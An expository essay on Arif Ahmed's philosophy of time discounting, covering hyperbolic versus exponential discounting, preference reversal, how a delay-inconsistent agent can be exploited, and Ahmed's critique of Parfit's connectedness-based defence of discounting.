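# Arif Ahmed on time discounting, self-control and dynamic consistency

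## Time preference, preference reversal and broken plans

Arif Ahmed is a British philosopher who was at Cambridge from 2000 to 2023. His best-known work defends evidential decision theory, the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, counting what the act indicates as well as what it causes. Two of his works concern choices spread over time. In *Rationality and Future Discounting* (2018), he asks whether Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher of personal identity, found a good reason for caring less about one's distant future than about one's near future. In *Self-Control and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2018), a chapter in a book edited by José Luis Bermúdez, he asks whether it can be rational to resist a temptation at the moment when giving in looks better.

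### Pure time preference

Most people would rather have $100 now than $100 in a year. Ahmed points out that this preference doesn't require any special attitude to time. People can invest the money now and have more than $100 by the end of the year. If they expect to be richer by then, an extra $100 will matter less to them than it does today. They might also die during the year, or the authorities might impose currency controls.

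None of this bears on what Ahmed calls pure time preference, which means preferring to have a benefit sooner even when one is certain that it would come later and be just as good. The benefit is well-being, which, unlike money, cannot earn interest. One unit of it is by definition worth as much as the next, however much one already has. Real people are never certain that they will be alive next year, but their choices can still show pure time preference. Someone who thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving to a certain date has an ordinary reason to halve the value of a reward due then. If she discounts it by more than half, and interest and growing wealth play no part, the excess is pure time preference.

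Many writers have thought that nothing can justify the excess. Plato attributed it to something like confusing what is far away with what is small, and Ahmed finds related diagnoses in David Hume and the economist A. C. Pigou. Ahmed thinks the best defence available is Parfit's, which appeals to the weakening of a person's psychological links with her later self. But he argues that it supports only a kind of discounting that leaves a person open to exploitation.

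### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

To discount a future reward is to value it less now because it comes later. The size of the discount depends on the delay, and most of the debate is about two formulas for this relationship. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (Ainslie 2012) sets out both. Let A be the reward's value if it came immediately, and D the delay in days.

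Exponential discounting: present value = A × δ^D

Hyperbolic discounting: present value = A / (1 + k × D)

The number δ (delta), between 0 and 1, is the share of value left after each day of waiting. Under the exponential formula, each day removes the same fraction of the remaining value. With δ = 0.8, that fraction is a fifth, whether the wait begins now or next year. Under the hyperbolic formula, where k measures impatience, the fraction depends on when the wait begins. With k = 1, waiting from today until tomorrow removes half of a reward's value, while waiting from the seventh day until the eighth removes only a ninth of what remains.

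Ahmed measures the same thing by the "discount value" of a delay: the number of units of well-being at the earlier date that one would accept in place of one unit at the later date. For the hyperbolic discounter just described, the discount value of a day's delay is 0.5 if it begins today and about 0.89 if it begins in a week. (Where delays of equal length, judged at one time, all have equal discount value, Ahmed speaks of delay-consistency.)

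Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, warns against thinking of the hyperbolic discounter as simply more impatient than the exponential one. A pair of curves that Ainslie draws, one exponential (δ = 0.794) and one hyperbolic (k = 0.9), shows why. Both discounters value a reward worth 10 units if immediate at about 1 unit when it is ten days off, but the hyperbolic curve falls faster at first and then flattens out. At a delay of one day, the exponential discounter values the reward at 7.9 units and the hyperbolic discounter at 5.3. At thirty days, the values are 0.01 and 0.36.

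Hyperbolic discounting can make a person change her mind without new information. Suppose she discounts with k = 1, so a reward of A units after D days is worth A/(1 + D) to her. She can have either 6 units on a certain day or 10 units a day later.

| Time until the 6 units | Value of the 6 units | Value of the 10 units, a day later | She prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 0.75 | 1.11 | the 10 units |
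| 1 day | 3.00 | 3.33 | the 10 units |
| Half a day | 4.00 | 4.00 | neither |
| None | 6.00 | 5.00 | the 6 units |

She prefers the larger reward both a week and a day before the smaller one arrives. Half a day before, she is indifferent, and after that she prefers the 6 units. This is a preference reversal, a switch from preferring the larger, later reward to preferring the smaller, sooner one as the sooner one comes near.

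An exponential discounter who values the two rewards at 6 and 5 at the moment of choice (δ = 0.5) values them at about 0.047 and 0.039 a week earlier. The ratio is the same, so although she is very impatient, she preferred the 6 units all along. With δ = 0.8 she would prefer the 10 units at every date. Bermúdez gives an everyday version in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*. An exponential discounter who takes $10 today over $11 tomorrow must also take $10 in 100 days over $11 in 101 days. But most people who won't wait until tomorrow for the extra dollar would probably wait the extra day if both payments were three months away.

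### Strotz's result

Other kinds of discounting besides hyperbolic can cause this problem, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz 1955). He imagined a consumer planning how to spread a fixed stock of goods over her life. She chooses the plan that now seems best to her, but is free to change it later. Strotz proved that even if her tastes and means turn out as she expected, she can be sure of keeping to the plan only if she discounts exponentially.

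His own illustration uses the years 1956 to 1958. Let λ(n) be the weight that the consumer gives to satisfactions n years away. In 1956 she gives 1957 the weight λ(1) and 1958 the weight λ(2). When 1957 comes, these weights become λ(0) and λ(1). She will divide her goods between the two years as planned only if the ratio of their weights is unchanged, which requires λ(2)/λ(1) = λ(1)/λ(0). The same must hold for every other pair of neighbouring years. Each year of delay must therefore multiply the weight by the same factor δ, and if the present has weight 1, then λ(n) = δ^n. Any other pattern will generally violate what philosophers and economists call dynamic consistency, which means still preferring, when the time comes, what one earlier planned to do, if one has learned nothing relevant.

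The proof assumes that the discount depends on how far off a date is and not on which date it is. In Strotz's example, any extra weight he gives to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday stays the same as the day approaches, but the weight will change if he gives the day little weight because it is months away. Rasmusen thinks this distinction matters more than the shape of any discount curve. A father planning for his young daughter might discount at 10% a year up to 2015 and 5% a year after that, because he expects her to become more patient. His plans stay consistent, since in 2014 he will still apply 5% to the years after 2015. They would become inconsistent if he always applied the 10% rate to the next seven years.

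Strotz thought that rationality requires the inconsistent consumer to take her conflict with her later self into account, but that the conflict alone does not make her irrational. Ahmed credits Strotz with the basic point about inconsistency but judges the consumer more harshly, because he takes the fact that she can be exploited as at least a ground for calling her preferences irrational.

### How far people discount this way

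Strotz did not specify a particular discount curve. The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed one in 1975, starting from Richard Herrnstein's finding that animals divide their efforts between two sources of reward in proportion to the rate, size and immediacy of the rewards from each. Ainslie applied this finding to single choices and derived a hyperbola, which he used to explain temptation without appealing to a surge of passion or a separate irrational part of the mind. On this view, a dieter who plans to refuse cake and then eats it applies the same discount curve both times, but the cake is closer in time when he eats it than when he makes the plan.

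A good deal of evidence fits this formula. Ainslie cites experiments in which both people and pigeons switched to the smaller reward as it came near, and others in which animals pecked a key whose only function was to spare them the later choice. He also reports that people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years often lost that preference when both payments were delayed by another three years. This last finding is evidence against a rival formula from the economist David Laibson, which most economists now use and call hyperbolic discounting. Laibson's formula discounts exponentially but reduces the value of everything that is not immediate by one further factor. It allows a preference to reverse only when the sooner reward is immediate, so it does not predict a reversal when the sooner reward is still a year away.

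A careful reader of these experiments might say that the question is still open, for at least two reasons.

The answers about $50 and $100 concern two different pairs of dates, so they do not show anyone changing her mind as one pair draws near. Daniel Read and colleagues looked for such changes directly in *Four days later in Cincinnati*. In two tests, they offered people a choice between a smaller, sooner sum and a larger, later one, first several weeks before the smaller sum was due and again immediately before. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that most people who change their minds will switch to the smaller sum, but the tests gave no evidence of this.

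A reversal does not prove that the person's discount curve is hyperbolic, either. In a review of *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, Pettigrew points to a finding by the psychologists Leonard Green and Joel Myerson that people discount large rewards less steeply than small ones. If the daily discount factor is 0.5 for the 6 units and 0.55 for the 10 units, two exponential curves produce a reversal. At the moment of choice the 6 units are worth 6 and the 10 units 5.5, but a week before they are worth about 0.05 and 0.08. Ahmed's questions arise in either case, because they concern what a person with such preferences has reason to do, however many such people there are.

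### Dealing with a later self who will disagree

Bermúdez illustrates the predicament with a simplified case. At a first time, t1, an agent resolves to hold out for a larger reward that will come at t3. At t2, in between, her preference has reversed, and she can drop the resolution and take a smaller reward. At t1 she can also bind herself, which guarantees the larger reward minus a cost, c.

The myopic chooser acts on whatever she prefers at the time. She sees no need at t1 to pay for a guarantee, and at t2 she takes the smaller reward. With the numbers used above, she ends up with 6 units.

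A sophisticated chooser predicts at t1 what she will want at t2 and plans around it. Like Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before he sailed past the Sirens, she binds herself if she can and if the benefit outweighs what she must give up. A week ahead, the 6 units she would otherwise end up with are worth 0.75 to her, and the guaranteed reward is worth (10 − c)/9, where c is the number of units she gives up to bind herself. She should therefore be willing to sacrifice up to 3.25 units. Strotz thought such behaviour common and sensible, and said he had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

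Sometimes you have no way to bind yourself in advance, and then sophistication can leave you worse off. Pettigrew discusses an example of Johanna Thoma's, in which you would like to watch one episode of a television series in your coffee break but know that after the first you will want a second. Beforehand, you prefer one episode to none, and none to two. If you are sophisticated, you foresee that watching one will lead to watching two, so you watch none, even though you prefer one episode to none before, during and after the break.

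The resolute chooser watches one episode and stops. In Bermúdez's case, she does not pay for a guarantee, holds out at t2 and collects all 10 units. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this policy by arguing that it serves some of a person's successive selves better and none worse. In the coffee break case, this is true if the alternative is watching nothing, but not if it is watching two episodes, because the self who has just finished the first would rather go on. Thoma also doubts that the defence is coherent, because it requires selves close enough to care about one another's resolutions but separate enough that the present one does not overrule the rest.

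It is also unclear what resolute choice could be. Bermúdez observes that if the designated driver wants to stay sober more than she wants a drink, she seems only to be doing what she most wants, and it is hard to see how she is exercising self-control. If she wants the drink more, then according to standard decision theory she should drink. Ahmed's solution is to ask what else she learns from her choice. Whether that should count depends on a dispute about the nature of rational choice.

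### Good news and good effects

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick brought into the literature in 1969. Spencer describes it in a review of *Newcomb's Problem*. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. Yesterday a very reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. On causal decision theory, one should choose the act with the best expected effects and ignore what it merely indicates. The agent should therefore take both boxes, because the money is already in place and the second box adds $1,000 whatever the first contains. On evidential decision theory, the agent should take only the opaque box, because doing so is excellent evidence that the million is there, even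 though it does nothing to put it there. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, an agent who takes one box can expect $990,000 and an agent who takes both can expect $11,000. Weirich (2015), in a review of Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes causal decision theory as aiming at good effects and evidential decision theory as aiming at good news. Ahmed grants that causal decision theory is the orthodoxy, but holds in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021) that its rival "gets choice right". He applies the same reasoning to temptation, where resisting today may be worth doing partly because it is evidence that one will resist again.

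## How two trades leave Alice worse off

Ahmed argues against some forms of discounting using an imaginary woman, Alice, who cares more about her well-being in the near future than in the distant future. Whether anyone can exploit her depends on two conditions, which are easy to confuse because both concern how she treats delays of the same length.

### Delay-consistency and stationarity

Delay-consistency requires that delays of the same length have the same discount value. Suppose Alice would now accept r units of well-being in three weeks instead of one unit in four weeks. If she is delay-consistent, she would also now accept r units in one week instead of one unit in two weeks. Ahmed writes V(T1, T2) for the discount value of a delay from T1 to T2 days from now, so delay-consistency means that V depends only on T2 − T1. This condition concerns Alice's preferences at a single time, so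 an interviewer could check it in one sitting.

Stationarity requires that Alice be equally patient at all times. If on 1 January she is indifferent between one unit that day and x units on 16 January, then on 12 January she must be indifferent between one unit that day and x units on 27 January. The interviewer would have to come back to check this, because the condition concerns her preferences at two different times.

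A hyperbolic discounter whose k never changes is stationary but not delay-consistent, because she always discounts near delays more steeply than distant ones. An exponential discounter who becomes more patient with age is delay-consistent at every moment but not stationary.

Callender points out in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that any two of delay-consistency, stationarity and dynamic consistency imply the third (though he calls Ahmed's delay-consistency "stationarity" and Ahmed's stationarity "invariance"). So someone who is stationary but not delay-consistent will change her mind about some pair of rewards as they come closer, and an exploiter only needs to find that pair.

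### Monday's trade and Tuesday's trade

On Monday, Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. For her, a one-day delay has a discount value of 0.8 if it begins in two days and 0.2 if it begins tomorrow. Her discounting is stationary, so she will apply the same two values on Tuesday. Ahmed admits the numbers are unrealistically dramatic.

On Monday, someone offers Alice 30 extra units on Thursday for 20 of her Wednesday units. Wednesday is two days away, so the 30 units are worth 0.8 × 30 = 24 Wednesday units to her, and she accepts. She now expects 40 units on Wednesday and 90 on Thursday.

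On Tuesday, the same person offers her 10 extra units on Wednesday for 40 of her Thursday units. Wednesday is now tomorrow, so the 40 units are worth 0.2 × 40 = 8 Wednesday units to her, and she accepts again. She ends up with 50 units on each day, instead of the 60 she would have had if she had refused both offers.

This makes Alice exploitable, meaning she is liable to accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off at some times and better off at none. Ahmed contrasts her with Bob, who cares equally about all times. On Monday Bob would give up 20 units for 30, but on Tuesday he would refuse to give up 40 for 10, so he would end up with 40 units on Wednesday and 90 on Thursday.

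In an appendix, Ahmed proves that the result does not depend on these numbers. It holds for any stationary person who gives different discount values to two delays of the same length. Suppose she is less patient about the nearer delay. While two dates are both far off, she needs little extra well-being to accept the wait between them, so she swaps some well-being on the earlier date for well-being on the later one. When the dates are closer, she needs more to accept the same wait, so she gives up later well-being at the new rate to get back some of the earlier well-being. An exploiter can always choose the amounts so that she ends up with less on both dates. If she is less patient about the more distant delay, the exploiter makes the swaps in the opposite direction. This can't happen to a stationary person who is delay-consistent, however impatient she is.

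Ahmed suggests that people who pay for a year's gym membership and then seldom go are a real example. But he notes that the economists who studied them offered another explanation, that people are overconfident about how often they will exercise.

### Whether foresight helps

So far Alice has been myopic, but Ahmed says in a footnote that even a sophisticated Alice, who sees both offers coming, will accept both. His paper does not include the sums that test this claim, but they follow from his numbers. On Monday, a Thursday unit is worth 0.8 of a Wednesday unit to Alice, so each outcome can be valued in Wednesday units.

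| Trades Alice makes | Units on Wednesday | Units on Thursday | Value to her on Monday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 60 | 60 | 108 |
| Monday's only | 40 | 90 | 112 |
| Tuesday's only | 70 | 20 | 86 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 90 |

Alice knows on Monday that she will accept Tuesday's offer if she gets it. Suppose that offer will come whatever she does on Monday. Then she can make both trades, worth 90, or only Tuesday's, worth 86, so she accepts Monday's offer. By her Monday values, that trade gives her 24 units in exchange for 20, whether or not another trade follows. Ahmed is right about this version of the case.

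But suppose she will get Tuesday's offer only if she accepts Monday's. If she refuses now, she keeps her original 60 and 60, worth 108 to her. If she accepts, she will make both trades and end up with an outcome worth 90. She can foresee this, so she should refuse Monday's offer and avoid the loss.

So Ahmed's claim holds only if the exploiter will offer the later trade whether or not Alice has made the earlier one. The method in his appendix makes this difficult with someone like Alice, who is less patient about nearer delays. There she starts with one unit on each date, and the later trade requires her to give up more than one unit on the second date. Unless her well-being can fall below zero, she can do this only if she has already made the earlier trade. An exploiter can avoid this problem by keeping the trades small, as Ahmed does in the example with 60 units.

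Alice would do better still if she could make Monday's trade and commit herself to refusing Tuesday's. She would then have 40 units on Wednesday and 90 on Thursday, worth 112 to her on Monday. If Tuesday's offer will come whatever she does on Monday, the best she can do without a commitment is 90, so she would give up as many as 22 Wednesday units to get one. If she can avoid Tuesday's offer by refusing Monday's, she can get 108 without a commitment, so a commitment is worth only 4 units to her. Bob gets the same 40 and 90 without giving up any units for a commitment.

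### Growing patience

The trades work because Alice values a delay at 0.8 on Monday but values the same delay at 0.2 on Tuesday. If she still valued it at 0.8, she would refuse Tuesday's offer, because she would be giving up the equivalent of 32 Wednesday units for 10. But that consistency would require her to be more patient on Tuesday about the day after tomorrow than she was on Monday, so she would no longer be stationary.

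Ahmed gives a formula for someone whose patience grows at the right rate. If t is the number of days since some starting date, then

V(T1, T2) at time t = (1 + t + T1) / (1 + t + T2)

On the starting date, a wait from tomorrow until the day after has a discount value of 2/3, so it reduces the reward's value to her by a third. A wait from the eighth day until the ninth has a discount value of 9/10, so it reduces the value by a tenth. A week later, when the eighth day is tomorrow, the discount value of that wait is still 9/10. She is delay-inconsistent at every moment, but she never changes her mind about two dated rewards. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, observes that such a person resembles someone with a fixed preference for earlier calendar dates. The father in Rasmusen's example kept to his plans for the same reason.

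Ahmed uses this point to correct a 1998 paper by P. D. Sozou about someone who discounts the future by her chance of living to see it. She faces a constant risk of death but does not know how high it is. Sozou showed that, given certain starting beliefs about the risk, she will discount hyperbolically, and concluded that her preferences will reverse. Ahmed accepts the hyperbolic discounting but not the reversal, because each day she survives is evidence that the risk is low, so she becomes more patient. For example, she might begin by giving herself a 1/2 chance of surviving the next day, and after a week put it at 8/9. If her starting beliefs give her a 1/(1 + T) chance of surviving T days, her discount values are exactly those of Ahmed's formula, and her preferences do not reverse.

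Ahmed thinks this escape is unsatisfactory because it makes Alice's concern for the future depend on how long she has already lived. He sees no reason why rationality should require her to care less on 1 January 2016 about 10 January than she cares on 1 June 2017 about 10 June. Sozou's discounter has such a reason, because her past survival is evidence about her chances of surviving longer, but Alice has none because hers is a pure time preference.

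Podgorski is unpersuaded, because someone who defends growing patience can call it permissible without calling it required, and so does not need to find a reason for it in Alice's past. People's other preferences change without anyone calling them irrational, as when a new parent comes to care less about a career. In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene similarly asks why one person must always discount at the same rate if two people may discount at different rates.

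These replies show that Ahmed has not established stationarity as a requirement. But they leave Alice less freedom than they seem to, because if exploitability is irrational and she is delay-inconsistent, her patience must grow at exactly the rate that preserves her earlier judgements.

It is also unclear how many people are stationary, because few experiments question people more than once. Callender reports one in rural Nigeria that did, in which about 43% of people changed their preferences between the same dated rewards. Only about half of these people were also delay-inconsistent. Failures of stationarity were more common than failures of either of the other two conditions. Some people may have had good reasons to change their preferences, since those who did so but were delay-consistent tended to be short of cash after an unexpected fall in income.

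### Whether exploitability is irrational

Ahmed cautiously concludes that Alice's losses give a reason to call her preferences irrational. He adds that the preferences are in any case inefficient and "in some sense self-frustrating", because she cheats herself out of future well-being.

The complaint can't simply be that Alice ends up with less well-being than she could have had. An exponential discounter who multiplies the value of well-being by 0.2 for each day of delay would refuse Monday's offer, because 30 Thursday units are worth only 6 Wednesday units to her, and accept Tuesday's. She would end up with 70 units on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday, a total of 90 compared with Alice's 100. Yet nobody would have exploited her, because she would be better off on Wednesday than without the trade.

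Alice's case is distinctive because she loses by her own standards at every time. On both Monday and Tuesday, she prefers 60 and 60 to 50 and 50. As Podgorski points out, if losing well-being overall were the problem, it would count against every preference for the near future, and nobody would need an argument about exploitation.

Podgorski doubts that even this proves her irrational. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Brian Hedden object that she never controls both choices at once. If she did, she would accept Monday's offer and refuse Tuesday's. Pettigrew has another objection. He thinks exploitable preferences are irrational only if some other preferences would serve the person better by all her own standards, whatever choices she faced. Bob's preferences would have protected Alice from the two trades. But if Tuesday's offer were the only one she received, Bob's preferences would lead her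 to refuse it, and on Tuesday she would regard that as a mistake.

Podgorski suggests a better version of the argument, modelled on Kant's ethics. By discounting as she does now, Alice commits herself to endorsing the same attitude in her future self, and it is irrational to endorse a combination of attitudes that makes her exploitable. In this version, the fault lies in what Alice thinks at a single time, so she is not required to be consistent over time. Podgorski admits that it is difficult to say what "endorsing" means. It can't mean wanting to have the attitude later, because on Monday Alice would give up as much as 22 units to stop herself from acting on it.

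Ahmed also used dynamic inconsistency as an objection to causal decision theory in his 2014 book. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, answers with a variant of one of Ahmed's cases. A predictor has put $100 in an opaque box if she foresaw that the agent would take it alone. A second box is empty. The agent may take one box, take both, or let a coin decide, and the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land. The agent then bets on whether the predictor foresaw the number of boxes correctly. A bet that she did wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that she did not wins $75 or loses $25. On the version of causal decision theory that Schwarz examines, an agent who must settle both choices in advance should toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong. An agent who makes them one at a time should take one box and bet that the predictor was right. Schwarz accepts that the advice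 differs but attributes this to the set-up. The agent who chooses step by step can count on the $100 being there and collects $125, while the planner has only an even chance of finding it. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, finds a case of Dmitri Gallow's more worrying, because in it a follower of causal decision theory pays $60 to swap whichever of three boxes she has taken.

Critics think followers of evidential decision theory can be pumped for money too. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent will see inside the opaque box before choosing unless she pays to keep it shut. Once she has seen the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so she will take both boxes. If the predictor is right about such people 99 times in 100, she would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid free information. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes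 another case of choice over time in which followers of evidential decision theory predictably do worse than followers of causal decision theory. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, on the assumptions behind these charges, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar charge. If so, the charge can't be used to choose between the two theories. Alice's preferences are harder to defend, because exponential discounting would have protected her from the two trades.

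Callender thinks non-exponential discounting is often rational. Only someone who knew that Alice would change her mind, and at what prices, could exploit her, and she may reasonably expect never to meet such a person. He also sees no reason why she should always honour her earlier preferences, since her tastes, values and information all change. We would find someone strange if he explained that he had bought a bright orange car because he had wanted one ten years ago. Steep hyperbolic discounting may even be the best policy for people whose lives are dangerous and uncertain.

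Much of this concerns ordinary reasons for discounting, which Ahmed sets aside from the start. Callender replies that the passage of time always brings ageing and other changes, so a preference that ignored them would have little to do with how anyone should choose. But he concedes that exponential discounting is the right standard where such changes don't matter, as when someone sets an alarm for the next morning. Alice's trades are a similar case, because only a day passes between them and she learns nothing relevant to what a unit of well-being is worth.

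Greene thinks Callender has shown only that if discounting is permissible at all, non-exponential discounting is permissible too. In Greene's view, mere nearness in time is a bad reason for preferring anything, even when a person also has other reasons. (If the risk of food poisoning is no reason to choose a fish and chip shop, it doesn't become one because the shop is also cheap.) This is an argument against all discounting for nearness, so it can't be used to defend the exponential kind. Greene concludes that we must either reject all such discounting or, if we refuse to criticise what people prefer, allow every form of it, which makes exponential discounting an unstable compromise.

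Parfit defends discounting by appealing to weakening psychological links, not to mere nearness, so the objection that nearness is arbitrary does not apply to his defence. Ahmed's argument might apply if discounting for those weaker links is delay-inconsistent.

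## How fading memories undermine Parfit's defence of discounting

### Parfit's argument

Many philosophers have held that a rational person cares equally about all parts of her future. Parfit (1984) rejects this requirement in *Reasons and Persons*. He grants for the sake of argument that it is irrational to care less about a day merely because it is further off. But he thinks a person can have another reason to care less about it, which is that she has fewer psychological links to the person she will be then.

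The argument depends on Parfit's view of personal identity. He thinks a person's survival consists in physical and psychological relations between her life at one time and at another, not in a soul or any other deep fact. He also thinks that two of the psychological relations are what fundamentally matter.

Someone is psychologically connected to her earlier self by direct links, which hold when she remembers an experience, carries out an intention, or keeps a belief, desire or character trait. Connectedness comes in degrees, since a person today might have several thousand links to a person yesterday, or only one. Parfit calls it strong if the number of links is at least half the number that hold over a day in the life of nearly every actual person. He was strongly connected to himself the day before, but not to himself twenty years earlier, because he remembered few of his experiences from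 that time.

Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. On each day of the twenty years, Parfit was strongly connected to himself the day before. He was therefore continuous with his much younger self, although few direct links remained. Unlike connectedness, continuity either holds or does not, and in an ordinary life it holds throughout. So continuity gives nobody a reason to care less about old age than about next week.

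Connectedness does seem to give a reason for discounting. Parfit imagines that he will have a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years. Connectedness is one of his two reasons for caring about his future, and in forty years there will be much less of it. He concludes that "it cannot be irrational for me to care less" about the later pain.

Parfit had once supported this conclusion with the general principle that it is not irrational to think an important relation matters less when it holds to a lesser degree. Shelly Kagan objected that this begs the question against anyone who thinks connectedness is an exception. Parfit accepted the objection and appealed to examples instead. Friendship, complicity and indebtedness can all reasonably matter less when there is less of them, and he thinks the same must be true of connectedness.

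Parfit accepts the objection that every part of a person's future is equally hers, but thinks this is too trivial to settle how much she should care about each part. The birds outside his window are in one sense as much his relatives as his children are, because they share distant ancestors with him, but this doesn't entitle them to an equal share of his money when he dies.

### How connections decay

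Parfit does not say how much less a person may care for a given loss of connectedness. The simplest rule is that concern falls in proportion to connectedness. Ahmed calls this simple discounting and thinks Parfit's wording most strongly suggests it. Suppose half of Alice's present mental states will still have direct links with her in a year, and a tenth in five years. Under this rule, she treats one unit of well-being in five years as worth 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, of a unit in one year.

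To test whether simple discounting is delay-consistent, Ahmed needs an account of how connections disappear. He assumes that a surviving connection is equally likely to break in the next short interval, however long it has already lasted. If r is the rate at which it breaks, the chance that it breaks in a very short time ΔT is r × ΔT. Its chance of surviving T days is then e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. Statisticians use the same model for the intervals between telephone calls arriving at an exchange.

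If all of Alice's connections had the same r, her connectedness with her future self would fall by the same fraction every day, and simple discounting would be exponential. But Ahmed thinks different kinds of connection fade at different rates. People forget most of what they see on an ordinary day, while their characters change slowly. He admits he cannot settle this empirical claim, but it is hard to doubt.

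He explains what follows by analogy with a lump of matter that starts with equal numbers of atoms of polonium-212, which decays very quickly, and uranium-235, which decays very slowly. At first the lump loses its original atoms fast because the polonium is decaying. As the surviving atoms become mostly uranium, the lump loses a smaller fraction of them each day, even though each isotope decays at a constant rate.

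Alice's mind is a mixture of the same kind. In Ahmed's example, memories and character traits have equal weight, and on an average day she loses half her memories and a fifth of her traits. (He says these rates are much too fast to be realistic.) Her connectedness with herself on a future day is the average of the share of her memories and the share of her traits that will remain.

| Days from now | Memories left | Traits left | Connectedness | Discount value of a one-day delay starting then |
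| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 0.445 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51.2% | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 21% | 0.11 | 0.79 |

For Alice, a one-day delay has a discount value of 0.68 if it starts tomorrow and 0.72 if it starts the day after. Memories make up about 38% by weight of the connections that will last until tomorrow, and she will lose half of those memories the following day. They make up only 28% of the connections that will last until the day after tomorrow. As the memories disappear, the discount value rises towards 0.8, the figure for character traits alone. Alice is therefore delay-inconsistent, and she is less patient about near delays than about distant ones.

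Ahmed proves in an appendix that this happens with any number of kinds of connection and any positive weights. Let wᵢ be the weight of kind i and rᵢ its rate of decay. Connectedness after x days is the sum of all the terms wᵢe^(−rᵢx). The discount value of a delay of d days is connectedness after x + d days divided by connectedness after x days. To see whether this value rises as the delay moves further off, Ahmed differentiates it with respect to x. The result has the same sign as a sum with one term for each pair of kinds, i and j:

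wᵢwⱼ × e^(−(rᵢ + rⱼ)x) × (rᵢ − rⱼ) × (e^(−rⱼd) − e^(−rᵢd))

The weights and the first exponential are always positive. The two brackets are both positive if kind i decays faster than kind j, and both negative if it decays more slowly, so their product is positive unless the two rates are equal, in which case it is zero. So if any two kinds decay at different rates, the discount value rises with x.

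### From decay to exploitation

The gap between 0.68 and 0.72 is much smaller than the gap behind the two trades that lost Alice ten units a day, but an exploiter can still use it. Suppose again that she expects 60 units on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she would trade 20 Wednesday units for 28 Thursday units, which are worth just over 20 Wednesday units to her. On Tuesday she would trade 28.5 Thursday units for 19.6 Wednesday units, because the Thursday units are now worth only about 19.5 to her. She ends up with 59.6 units on Wednesday and 59.5 on Thursday.

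This assumes that she applies the same discount values on both days. She will if she replaces the memories and traits she loses, because she measures Tuesday's connectedness from her mind as it is on Tuesday, when memories again have half the weight. If she replaced nothing, traits would make up more of her mind on Tuesday, and she would still value the wait from Wednesday to Thursday at 0.72.

For the same reason, Parfit's defenders cannot easily appeal to the growing patience that would protect Alice. Next year, she may have just as many links with herself nine days ahead as she has now. Ahmed points out that neither of Parfit's relations would therefore give her a reason to be more patient next year.

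An exploiter may not be able to take much from a real person. Parfit says that his discount rate "will seldom apply over the near future", because he is not much more closely connected to himself tomorrow than to himself next month. This suggests that he gives little weight to everyday memories, most of which will be gone by next month. Ahmed's proof holds however small that weight is, but if it is very small, Alice's discounting will be nearly exponential and her losses tiny.

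### Adding continuity

Simple discounting leaves out continuity, although Parfit thinks it matters too. Ahmed considers three ways to include it.

Alice might give continuity some weight of its own, because two future people could be equally connected to her though only one of them is continuous with her. On Parfit's view only that one could be Alice, so it might matter to her which of them gets the benefit. Her concern for a future day would then be a weighted average of her connectedness with the person who enjoys the benefit and a fixed amount, which is included only if that person is continuous with her. Ahmed writes λ (lambda) for the weight of the fixed amount. If λ is 0, Alice is a simple discounter, and if it is 1, she cares equally about every day of her life.

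With any weight in between, she is still delay-inconsistent. Continuity behaves like a connection that never decays, like an inert substance added to the polonium and uranium. With λ = 0.2 and the rates in Ahmed's example, the discount value of a one-day delay is about 0.77 if it starts tomorrow and 0.82 if it starts the day after. Even if all of Alice's connections decayed at one rate, so that simple discounting would be exponential, adding a fixed amount for continuity would make her delay-inconsistent.

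Alternatively, Alice might care about a future person in proportion to connectedness, but only if that person is continuous with her. Her future selves within her own lifetime always meet this condition, so she discounts exactly as a simple discounter does.

She might instead ignore connectedness and weight each future day by her confidence that the person who lives through it will be continuous with her. Ahmed thinks this would plausibly be delay-consistent. If each connection she loses is replaced by another that is equally likely to decay, the chance of a break in continuity depends only on the length of the delay. But the proposal justifies only ordinary caution about dying, not pure time preference, because if she is certain of surviving, her confidence is 1 for every day.

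Ahmed does not say that these are the only possible rules, and at least one other avoids the difficulty. Alice's concern could fall whenever her connectedness falls, but not in proportion to it. Her connectedness over the next three days will be 0.65, 0.445 and 0.32. If she gave those days weights of 0.7, 0.49 and 0.343, and kept multiplying by 0.7 each day, she would always care less about days to which she was less connected, and she would discount exponentially. Parfit says only that his concern "may correspond" to the degree of connectedness, which seems to leave room for this. But nothing in his argument favours these weights over others. Someone with a different mixture of memories and traits would need a different rule, and her only reason for choosing it would be to avoid exploitation.

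### Whether anyone knows the rates

Ahmed considers the objection that this argument over-intellectualises how people think about their futures. Nobody knows how likely a given memory is to last a year. Someone who knew nothing about the different rates at which her memories fade might estimate that her connections as a whole decline exponentially, and simple discounting would then be delay-consistent.

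Ahmed replies first that Parfit was describing how people may rationally care about their futures, not how they think. If Parfit's standard applies to people who don't know the rates, it should also apply to otherwise identical people who do. The people who know the rates would be exploitable, and Ahmed thinks this casts doubt on the standard for everyone.

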